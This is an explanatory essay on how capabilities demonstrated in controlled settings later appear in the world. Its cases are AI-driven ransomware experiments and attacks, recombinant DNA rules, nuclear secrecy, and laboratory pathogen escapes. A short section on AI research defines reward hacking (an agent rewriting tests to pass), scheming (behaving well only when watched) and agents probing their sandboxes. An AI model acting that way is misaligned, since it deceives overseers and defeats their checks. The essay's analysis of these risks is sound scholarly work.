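# From controlled demonstration to the real world: historical precedents and what they say about containment

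## What a controlled demonstration is and what containment assumes

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known ransomware powered by artificial intelligence. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files to extort money, and in this case an AI model wrote the malicious code while the program ran. Within about a week ESET learned that researchers at New York University (NYU) had built the program as an experiment. The following July, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that another security firm, Sysdig, had found what it believed was a real ransomware attack run by an AI model.

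Physicists, microbiologists and programmers have long demonstrated things under conditions they controlled, and some of those things have later appeared where nobody controlled the conditions. Researchers in each field have asked whether the experiment led to the later event, how much time passed between the two, and how effective the barriers around the experiment were. They have used different vocabularies, so a common set of terms helps.

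A controlled environment is a setting, such as a laboratory, a test field, a range for practising cyberattacks or an isolated computer, in which experimenters choose the conditions and intend to limit effects on anything outside. A demonstration is the first documented showing, in such a setting, that something can be done or does happen. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a program worked through a ransomware attack on isolated test machines. Security researchers call such a program a proof of concept, meaning a working example that shows an attack is possible but is not intended for use in a real one. Transfer is the later appearance of the demonstrated capability or behaviour outside the controlled environment, whether or not the demonstration caused it. Containment is the set of barriers meant to keep a thing, or the knowledge of how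 to make it, inside that environment.

The lag is the time between a demonstration and the first documented appearance of the demonstrated capability in the real world. From ESET's announcement to Muncaster's report, it was a little over ten months, but the figure depends on how narrowly one describes the capability. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* noted that in August, the month of ESET's announcement, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a criminal's use of its Claude model in a theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. The lag was therefore zero or even negative if the capability is "an AI model does much of the work of extortion". If the model must do all of the work, the lag may not have ended yet, because a person set up the infrastructure for the 2026 attack, found the initial credentials and chose the victim, according to ITPro's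 *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*.

### Three meanings of "contained"

A person who calls an experiment contained may be making any of three claims. The object claim is that the particular strain, file or device stays inside. The reproduction claim is that nobody outside can make another. The inference claim is that the result inside is weak evidence of what will happen outside, because the experimenters arranged conditions that do not occur there.

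The object claim can hold while the reproduction claim fails. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out draft rules for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), written after a 1975 conference on the hazards of joining genes from different species. The rules were meant to keep the altered bacteria in the laboratory, but not the method. The drafting committee expected scientists to publish, and asked only that their papers describe the containment procedures. A reader with a suitable laboratory could therefore repeat the work even if none of the original bacteria escaped.

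Theft reverses the pattern by releasing the object without the ability to reproduce it. Someone who copies the trained parameters of a secret AI model can run the model without having the skill or the computers to train another like it.

The inference claim can fail even when nothing crosses a barrier. Suppose a company finds in a staged test that its model cheats. The test files stay inside the company and nobody elsewhere repeats the test, but customers are using the same model, or another that the company trained by the same methods. If the cheating came from the training rather than the test setup, customers will encounter it too.

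The NYU program shows how easily the three claims are confused. Its makers uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and ESET found it there, so the object claim failed. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the program did not work outside the laboratory set-up, so this had little effect. The reproduction claim was weak from the start. The team released no usable samples, but Raz and colleagues wrote that anyone with ordinary hardware could replicate the attack by downloading an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it.

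There was a respectable argument for the remaining claim, the inference claim. The experiment assumed that the attacker was already inside the victim's machine, and it left out spreading to other machines, staying hidden and surviving a clean-up. Success in the test therefore did not show that a whole attack would succeed. According to Sysdig, the 2026 attack did include spreading and persistence. A reader who had taken the experiment's omissions for limits of the technology would have been wrong within a year.

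### Barriers and the assumptions under them

Barriers come in five kinds.

- Physical barriers are walls, airlocks, filtered air and control over who enters; the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* graded them from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, sealed suites where staff change clothes and shower.
- Biological barriers are weaknesses in an organism, natural or engineered, that keep it from living or spreading outside.
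- Technical barriers are restrictions in software and networks; the NYU team, for instance, let its program reach the AI model over the internet and nothing else.
- Legal barriers are laws, licences, contracts and conditions on money: NIH (2024) can suspend or end research funding at an institution that breaks its containment rules.
- Secrecy barriers hold back what an outsider would need in order to repeat the work, as the NYU team did with its scripts and its records of requests to the model.

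Physical, biological and technical barriers mostly support the object claim, and secrecy mostly supports the reproduction claim. Law can support either when people obey it or fear the penalty. No barrier supports the inference claim, which is a judgement about how closely the test resembled the world and has to be argued for.

Every barrier rests on containment assumptions, which are beliefs that must be true for the experiment to be safe, such as "the network is isolated" or "the organism cannot survive outside". These often go unstated, but the recombinant DNA draft was unusually open about its own. Its standard host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and much depended on the belief that K-12 does not settle in the human bowel. The draft cited experiments that fed the strain to people and calves, but warned that the results might not generalise because so much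 depends on the other bacteria present in a given person. Antibiotics disturb those bacteria, so the draft told anyone taking antibiotics to stay away from the work during treatment and for seven days afterwards. Outsiders can check an assumption when it is stated with its evidence and known exceptions in this way.

For a more heavily weakened class of host the draft set a number: under conditions resembling nature, no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to keep the foreign DNA going. Numbers like this invite multiplication. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist who commented on the draft, proposed testing separately for the probability of escape, of survival outside and of harm. Put together, they give

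P(harm outside) = P(escape) × P(survival, given escape) × P(harm, given escape and survival).

Suppose that one cell in a thousand escapes and one in 100 million of those survives. Then one cell in 100 billion both escapes and survives, whether or not it does harm. This is right only if the survival figure still holds in the laboratories where escapes happen, and there is reason to doubt that. The draft required periodic tests to confirm that the weakening mutations were still present. A laboratory that neglects its air filters may also neglect those tests, and then the cells that escape are more likely to be ones that can survive. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault defeats several barriers, so they do not fail independently. Another commentator, the lawyer Peter Barton Hutt, thought physical containment was too exposed to human error and wanted to rely mainly on biological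 containment wherever there was any risk. He had a point about physical containment, but biological containment also depended on people, who had to build the weakened strain, label it and keep testing it.

### Four links between a demonstration and a later event

When something appears in a laboratory and afterwards outside, one of four links may connect the two events.

- Escape: the same object got out.
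- Learning: other people learned from the demonstration, whether from a full description or from the bare news that the thing works.
- Shared origin: both events arose separately from the same cause, for example a new tool that became available to everyone at once.
- No link: the resemblance is a coincidence, or it disappears on a closer look.

The order of the dates does not show which of the four applies, because a demonstration can come first under any of them. A demonstration will also tend to look like the earlier event even when it was not, because academic researchers publish promptly and date their work, while criminals and secret state programmes hide what they can do until they are caught.

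The criminal whose activity Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 almost certainly did not learn from the NYU project. The criminal was at work before that disclosure, and the NYU project drew public notice only at the end of the month. It is much more likely that the two had a shared origin, because capable AI models were on sale and a university team and a criminal each saw what the models could do.

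The 2026 attack is harder to classify. Neither Muncaster nor ITPro mentions any connection to the NYU work, and the attack used software flaws that were already public, some of them years old. Both facts again favour a shared origin, but the attackers could still have learned from the NYU program, which the press covered widely.

Other kinds of evidence are stronger than dates. If something escaped, the copy found outside matches the original, for example in its genetic sequence or a file's digital fingerprint. ESET (2025) published fingerprints of the NYU samples, so anyone who finds a copy can recognise it. Evidence of learning includes borrowed code, citations, stolen papers and testimony. A shared origin is convincing when the outside group started work before it could have heard of the demonstration. The absence of any link is hardest to establish, and in practice it is the conclusion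 left when a search finds no evidence of one.

The links between a demonstration and a later event can also combine. A demonstration may bring forward by a year something that would have happened anyway, and then there is no clear answer to whether it caused the later event. It is more useful to ask what would have happened, and when, without the demonstration.

### Four terms from AI research

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps with little human input. It issues a command, receives the result and uses that result to select the next command. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment where people run software or an AI agent so that it cannot affect other systems. The NYU team ran its program in a sandbox set up to look like a company's server.

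Agents make sandboxes harder to reason about. An engineer can in principle read the steps of a conventional program, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs, and some of them may probe the sandbox itself. The containment assumptions therefore have to cover every tool and connection the agent can reach, including those nobody expected it to use.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. For example, an agent told to fix a program until all its tests pass could rewrite the tests instead, and a grader that counts only passing tests would reward it just as much as if it had fixed the program. Saying that an AI system is scheming is a stronger claim. It means the system covertly pursues aims that its users or developers did not intend, for instance by behaving well only when there are signs that it is being monitored.

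The difference between them is concealment to further an aim, which is difficult to prove from outside. An agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or hiding something, and the deletion looks the same either way. Researchers usually look for both behaviours in scenarios built for the purpose, so a sceptic can reply that the scenario produced the behaviour, which raises the inference claim again.

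### What counts as a case

To count as a case, an episode needs a dated demonstration, a dated appearance outside the controlled setting, and a link between the two that someone has documented or that informed people openly dispute.

"Outside" also needs a standard, at least for software, and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a good one. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, CISA counts a software flaw as exploited "in the wild", meaning in real attacks and not in a test, when it has reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, even against a decoy machine, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not. CISA adds that publishing a proof of concept can make real attacks more likely, but does not show that any have happened or will.

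By that standard the NYU program was never in the wild, although the press presented it that way. ESET described it as a proof of concept on the day of the announcement, and OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) recorded no actual harm. A file can leave the laboratory and sit on a public website without anyone using it in an attack.

Requiring a link excludes pairs that seem related only when placed side by side. Disputed links still count because people still argue about the origins of some of the most consequential episodes. The NYU program and the 2026 attack are a borderline pair because both have reliable dates but nobody has documented a link between them. They can help measure lag, but they are not evidence that demonstrations cause attacks.

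Every case that meets these requirements has transferred or may have, so counting these cases cannot give the base rate, the share of all demonstrations of a kind that transfer. To estimate it, researchers would need to list demonstrations without regard to their outcomes and then track what happened to each, including those that never left the laboratory.

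## Knowledge that something works: nuclear weapons and the limits of secrecy

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in secret and lost its monopoly four years after the first test. Historians know the episode in unusual detail because several countries worked on the same problem and have since made many of their records public. It is a case of transfer by learning. At a minimum, people elsewhere could learn that the bomb had worked.

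That single fact was worth a great deal. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, few wartime secrets mattered more than the bare feasibility of the bomb. No government could tell whether the work would take years or decades, and one that committed too little would lose everything it had spent. Put very simply, a government gains by trying if

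p × V > C,

where p is the probability that the thing can be built at all for the price, V is what it is worth to that government, and C is the price. If p is one in ten, V has to be more than ten times C. A successful demonstration moves p close to one without giving away a single detail of the method. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and he testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", as Burr (2003) recounts in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*.

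A demonstration can also raise V, because a weapon is worth more to a state whose rival has one. Both changes usually happen at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much simply knowing that the weapon works contributed.

### From Chicago to the Soviet test

Secrecy about nuclear fission started late. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938 and published almost at once. The physicist Leo Szilard then asked a French team not to publish evidence that fission could sustain a chain reaction, in which each split sets off others, but the team published it in the spring of 1939. American, British, German and Soviet physicists therefore all started from the same published research, and all four governments made decisions about a bomb during the war.

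Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, according to Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet project that September, but Ord puts its size in 1943 at only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The United States tested its first bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Two weeks after that, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the Soviet programme involved more than 600,000 people, most of them miners, prospectors and builders, according to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

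| Demonstration | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| High-yield hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

Soviet spies delivered detailed documents on the American bomb of 1945. On Holloway's reading, they delivered nothing on the hydrogen bomb design that eventually worked, yet Soviet scientists took less time to match that design than the 1945 bomb. By the 1950s the Soviet Union had the reactors, plants and trained staff it had lacked in 1945. The comparison suggests that industrial capacity affected the speed of Soviet progress more than information did.

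Many Western soldiers and politicians had expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb, as The New York Review of Books noted in its review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. But for Moscow the 1949 test was late, because Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had first promised a bomb for 1947.

### What spies, print and the news each contributed

The Soviet leadership had good intelligence about the atomic bomb long before acting on it. In the autumn of 1941 a spy in London passed on a British committee's finding that a bomb was possible. The leadership did not act, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. By the summer of 1945 the leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project and still felt no urgency, according to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie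 Corporation of New York (1995). The destruction of Hiroshima was evidence that, unlike a stolen report, could not have been faked.

Proof of feasibility may explain only part of the change. The war ended that same month, which freed people and money, and Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb as a political weapon, so V rose along with p. A later episode separates the two. Soviet physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act on their advice. Then President Truman announced that the United States would build one, and Stalin signed the Soviet decrees before the end of February 1950. Nobody had yet shown that such a bomb would work, so the announcement prompted the decrees mainly by raising V.

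In the clearest case, from 1954, knowing that the Americans had solved a design problem seems to have helped Soviet scientists solve it too. Holloway thinks that American tests that spring, whose debris Soviet aircraft collected, prompted the Soviet scientists to find the design that worked. They did not extract the design from the debris. In a letter written shortly before their own test, they said they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions.

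Ord writes that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The two-year figure rests mainly on plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. Spies told Moscow about the plutonium route in March 1943, and it would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. But the Soviet project was tiny for most of that period, so it could make only limited use of the head start. Stolen documents did provide the design of the first bomb, because Kurchatov and his chief designer were under pressure to be quick and chose to copy the American one. The project also benefited from 100 tons of uranium oxide that Soviet officers found hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this find alone brought his first reactor forward by a year. Historians are still identifying spies, though the Soviet project could not necessarily use the additional information they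 passed on. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported on Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

The third candidate is published information. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The government sold it to anyone, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) mentions a copy that cost thirty-five cents. Groves expected scientists to talk once they left the project. Publishing much of the information let him define clearly what was still secret and prosecute anyone who disclosed it. Ord judges that the Smyth Report would have helped most countries greatly but the Soviet Union rather little, since spies had already supplied much of its content. The Soviets mainly used it to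 confirm what the spies had sent.

The one exception came from an attempt to restore secrecy. The first printing of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about a reactor problem that Groves's staff had meant to leave out, and they cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and saw from the cut that the problem mattered. Similarly, in 1940 Soviet physicists had noticed that prominent American scientists no longer appeared in the journals and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

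Openly published research could also go unnoticed. American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in a prominent journal, but Soviet scientists followed up on it only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium. A successful demonstration also helps scientists recognize which papers matter.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four states had tested a bomb, and American officials wanted to know how many more could, a question they called the "Nth country problem". In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American nuclear weapons design laboratories, decided to test part of the question with an experiment. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967)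 describes the aim as finding out whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience, using only unclassified literature, could produce a credible design with a militarily significant explosive force.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them was a specialist. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken one semester. At his interview, Selden tried to show off what little nuclear physics he knew and was puzzled that the interviewer did not seem to care. He understood why only when he heard about the experiment.

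The rules were meant to keep secret knowledge from leaking to the designers, who had to avoid all classified material and document every source they used. They could put questions to a committee of laboratory staff, but only in writing, because a weapons expert's facial expression might give away an answer. American law treated whatever they worked out as secret from the moment they wrote it down, so they needed security clearances to read their own notes.

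They also kept a record of possible leaks. When a colleague began to tell Dobson what had surprised him most about thermonuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left. Dobson observed that he and the others took such remarks seriously only because they knew the speaker had access to secrets. The missing names in the journals had the same effect on a larger scale.

Livermore had planned for the work to take one year. The three designers completed a first design in December 1965 and submitted their final one in September 1966, and the laboratory assessed it in a hypothetical test in April 1967. The work had taken three man-years. The designers had chosen the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem, but they believed the design was credible without a real test. A State Department notice from the time said that they had "succeeded in achieving a workable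 nuclear weapons design", according to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified records.

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less impressed. They checked the design with computer programs that the designers did not have, and got results that disagreed with two of the designers' figures. They called confidence in the expected explosive force "unwarranted". They also objected that the government of a small country might have wanted quick results rather than an appealing problem to solve. Censors have removed most of their critique, including the figures.

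People have argued ever since about whether the experiment succeeded. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no evidence that it had and suspected that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, a fraction of the Hiroshima explosion. But Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them it would have been of the same order as Hiroshima. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought that phrase too vague to settle much. The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) left the question open. But records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 show that Frank opened official briefings by saying the experiment was a success, so the designers were not alone in thinking so. Most likely, the laboratory expected the device to work to some degree, and Eby and Germain were right that its designers could not have known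 how well. Outsiders cannot check this while the numbers remain secret.

Even a complete success would have proved less than the headlines suggested. Under one rule, the designers had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed procurement and manufacture from the problem. The committee also stood in for the teams who would have run experiments in a real country. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But they worked part-time and were cut off from colleagues who could have criticised their ideas, and a real programme would avoid both handicaps.

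The experiment also could not isolate the value of knowing that a bomb works. The designers named two advantages they had over wartime Los Alamos, where American scientists had designed the first bombs. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had a large scientific literature published since 1945. No comparison group worked without one of these advantages. The experiment does support the claim that, twenty years after Hiroshima, keeping the details secret added perhaps a few man-years to the work a competent newcomer needed to design a bomb on paper.

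### Why so few states followed

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or 20 Kennedy warned of, which suggests that design was not the main obstacle. After the United States and the Soviet Union, Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired weapons since.

The largest obstacle is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. By Ord's figures, separating the right form of uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, compared with 8% for all the scientific work. At its peak, the project employed about one American in a thousand. An appendix to the Livermore report estimated that a country whose bomb had been designed by three people would need several hundred staff for its plutonium plant, which would cost about $60 million to build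 and about $10 million a year to run.

Groves tried to corner the supply of ore and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Within a year the Soviet Union had found large deposits in its zone of Germany. Uranium is too common in low-grade ore for anyone to monopolise it for long. The lasting barrier has been the plant that turns ore into bomb material. That plant has become cheaper because small teams perfected uranium centrifuges after the war, which Ord rates as about 50 times more efficient than the other enrichment methods.

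Plant and material are not enough without people who know how to use them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that much of what weapons designers know is tacit, held by experienced people rather than in documents and learned mainly by working alongside them. A state that obtains the blueprints therefore has to reinvent much of the rest. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, built on this idea and treated the loss of such skills as one part of permanently dismantling a weapons complex.

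The physicists who started the Manhattan Project did not foresee how hard it would be to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Dennis adds that Livermore opened in 1952 with full access to the documents from Los Alamos, yet its first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore was trying novel designs, however, which makes its failures weaker evidence about the difficulty of copying an existing one. Pakistan is a better example. According to press reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave it a blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this hardly sped up its programme.

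The Livermore experiment fits this argument better than it first seems to, because the rule about materials removed the work that most depends on practical skill. Eby and Germain also faulted the newcomers for misplaced confidence, a failure of the judgement that designers acquire by experience. Tacit knowledge does eventually become less scarce, because manufacturers build it into equipment and states can hire people who have it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it.

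Treaties make the material barrier more effective. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear material. Reactors and enrichment plants are large enough for inspectors to monitor, unlike a design on paper. Holloway considers the system fairly successful, but the number of nuclear states doesn't directly measure its effect, because many governments never wanted a bomb.

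Secrecy delays the spread of nuclear weapons, as is commonly said, but scarce materials slow it more than they contain it. The usual estimates of how much time espionage saved imply that perfect secrecy about details would have delayed the Soviet bomb by another year or two. The Soviet Union in ruins and North Korea in poverty both got the materials they needed once their leaders put the bomb first. The need for material and plant keeps out small groups and less committed governments, and it makes other attempts take years, which gives time to notice them. Ord, who had AI in mind, expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years, even from a group as guarded as Los Alamos. Where a capability needs no rare material and no large plant, inspectors have nothing to count, and a delay of that length is most of the protection left.

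## Organisms that left laboratories and field trials

The need for industrial facilities and staff slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. An escaped organism can spread without them, because a virus in a host, a bacterium or a grass seed can reproduce wherever conditions suit it. The danger it poses may therefore grow after the day it escapes, whereas a chemical spill is usually at its worst on the day it happens.

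For a disease, growth depends on what epidemiologists call R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If R is 2, one case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection. If R is below 1, the chain dies out. Luck also counts for a lot at the start, because the first infected person may happen to infect nobody, and many escapes come to nothing for that reason. The odds get worse as more organisms get out. If each of n escaped seeds has the same small and independent chance q of founding a population, the chance that at least one succeeds is

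1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q, the chance that a single escaped seed founds a population, is one in a million. A thousand escaped seeds then have about a 0.1% chance of founding a population. A barrier that stops 99.9% of three billion seeds lets three million through, and those have about a 95% chance.

People also tend to notice escapes late. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in his laboratory in December 2003 and soon afterwards flew abroad to a conference. An escaped plant can go unnoticed for years if it looks like the plants around it.

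Most organisms that have escaped from laboratories were natural pathogens that already existed outside, so their escapes are evidence about barriers more than about the transfer of a new capability. A grass that two companies engineered and planted in Oregon did carry a new trait, so its escape did transfer a new capability.

### What the published accident reports contain

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest recent survey of laboratory accidents. It is a scoping review, which maps what others have published without estimating a rate. The reviewers searched a medical index, two biosafety databases and an outbreak-alert service for reports in English, Chinese and German. Two of them searched separately and compared results, and a third checked the data. They excluded reports that gave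 too little detail or described exposure without infection.

Ninety-four usable reports describe infections that 309 people caught through laboratory work, involving 51 pathogens. Eight people died: three of meningococcal disease, two of plague, and one each of salmonella, Ebola and the human form of mad cow disease. Half of the infections came from a single type of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. The largest outbreak, of 109 cases across 38 American states, mainly affected students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Only three infections involved pathogens in the highest of the four risk groups, perhaps because few people work with these pathogens and the strictest rules apply to them.

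Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural error, a broad category that includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and breaches of the rules that were only suspected. The share is high largely because 150 cases of one type of salmonella fell into this category. Without that type, procedural error is still the largest category, but it accounts for about 41% of the remaining 155 infections. Needle injuries, spills and unknown causes each made up between 7% and 9% of the full total.

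The review counted escapes separately and found 16. In four of them the pathogen got out of its immediate enclosure but not past the laboratory's outer barrier.

| Organism or disease | Escapes | Infections the review lists |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 3 | None |
| SARS | 3 | 13 people |
| Polio | 3 | 8 or 10 people, in India |
| Brucellosis | 2 | 10,528 people, in Lanzhou, China |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 2 | 6 animals inside an American laboratory; no figure for the British outbreak |
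| Smallpox | 1 | None |
| Melioidosis | 1 | 2 primates |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1 | None |

Most of these escapes harmed few people or none, but the Lanzhou escape infected 34 times as many people as all 94 reports of laboratory infections combined. It began in 2019 at a factory making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that people can also catch. The factory used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria left the building in its waste gas. An average over the 16 escapes would mean very little because Lanzhou accounts for nearly all of the cases.

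Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg". Reporting is voluntary in many places, and serious accidents are more likely to be published. Investigators can also miss a laboratory infection when the same disease is common in the surrounding town. SARS had stopped spreading by the time of the later laboratory cases, so any new patient was bound to prompt questions about laboratories, whereas a technician's ordinary stomach infection does not. Of the 309 infections, 238 occurred in the United States and 11 in China, a gap that probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in safety.

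Ross and Harper write that most countries do not require laboratories to document or report accidental breaches. Even where laboratories must record accidents in a ledger, they often don't report them further, because workers fear reprisals, managers fear embarrassment, and governments don't want to be listed as outbreak hotspots. The recent count of 309 laboratory infections in two decades cannot be compared with the nearly 4,000 that earlier surveys counted up to 1976 to show a trend, because the earlier researchers also questioned laboratory staff directly and so found accidents that nobody had published.

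No one can turn them into a rate either, because the review has no count of laboratories or hours worked to divide by. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, also note that there are few data on how often laboratory accidents happen.

### Assumptions that failed

Several of the best-known escapes infected people who did not work with the pathogen. In 1973, a technician at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, whose research was on lung disease, often used equipment in a smallpox laboratory. She sometimes stood close by while a colleague handled the virus. She caught smallpox and survived, but two people visiting the patient in the next hospital bed caught it from her and died. The laboratory's precautions were based on the assumption that only people working with the virus were at risk.

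In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She became the last person known to have died of the disease. Nobody seriously doubts that the laboratory was the source, since the world's last natural case had occurred ten months earlier. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a duct, but a prosecution of the university failed and the route remains in dispute.

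SARS escaped from three laboratories after the 2003 epidemic ended. In Singapore, one person caught the virus after a university laboratory followed improper procedures. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it after handling a leaking bag of samples without the right protective equipment, and later flew to a conference. The authorities quarantined 95 of his contacts, and nobody else fell ill. In Beijing, two workers at a national institute caught the virus independently in the spring of 2004, although both worked on diarrhoeal disease and neither handled live SARS virus. A panel of experts thought the likely source was a batch of virus that colleagues had taken out of the high-containment area, believing it was dead. Ross and Harper give nine infections and one death, while the review lists 11 cases. The review's count of eight deaths covers only laboratory infections, so it excludes the woman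 who died, who was the mother of one of the two workers.

Staff in Beijing assumed that treatment had killed everything in the batch. American military laboratories made the same assumption when they shipped anthrax that had survived incomplete treatment, an error discovered in 2015. Walls and airlocks don't prevent this kind of escape, because staff carry the material out deliberately, believing it is dead.

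In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright, an animal disease research site in southern England. Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from the site in wastewater. Staff relied on treatment in a holding tank to make the waste harmless, but the treatment was inadequate and the pipes that carried the waste away were old and damaged. As a result, live virus soaked into the soil, and vehicles probably carried the soil to a farm. About 2,000 animals were culled, and the European Union banned British exports of livestock and meat. The official review described a "creeping degradation of standards" at the site, which suggests that the treatment and the pipes failed from a common cause.

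In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus spread from China and the Soviet Union to the rest of the world, twenty years after H1N1 had disappeared from human circulation. It was almost identical genetically to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so a virus that had been passing from person to person since then should have been quite different. Most virologists infer that somebody had kept it in a freezer, but they disagree about whether it escaped in a laboratory accident, came from a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough, or got out some other way. If it came from a vaccine trial, no containment barrier failed, because people released the virus deliberately and were wrong about what it would do.

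Stored H1N1 virus had become more dangerous over the years because people born after 1957 had no immunity to it. Laboratories also do not always know what they have stored. In July 2014, staff moving laboratories on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten ampoules of smallpox virus in cold storage.

The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved, and Ross and Harper call it "undetermined". A count of laboratory escapes should therefore exclude the pandemic until better evidence exists.

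### The Oregon bentgrass

Creeping bentgrass is a fine-leaved grass that golf clubs use for putting greens. In the 1990s the lawn-care firm Scotts and the seed company Monsanto engineered a variety that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, so that greenkeepers could spray a whole green and kill only the weeds. The plant is especially hard to contain because wind carries its pollen, its seeds are tiny, its stems creep along the ground and take root, and each plant lives for several years. It also crosses with wild relatives, some of which already grew near the trial site.

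Scotts had run dozens of field trials of its transgenic creeping bentgrass before larger fields were planted for seed. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, point out that studies in greenhouses or on small plots cannot show how far genes move across a landscape. In 2002, while the grass was still under federal regulation, farmers planted 162 hectares of it north of Madras, in central Oregon. The fields lay inside a 4,500-hectare control area, where the state's agriculture department set isolation distances and other rules to keep the new gene away from related plants. The state had chosen irrigated land surrounded by dry sagebrush, across the mountains from the valley where most of Oregon's grass-seed industry is.

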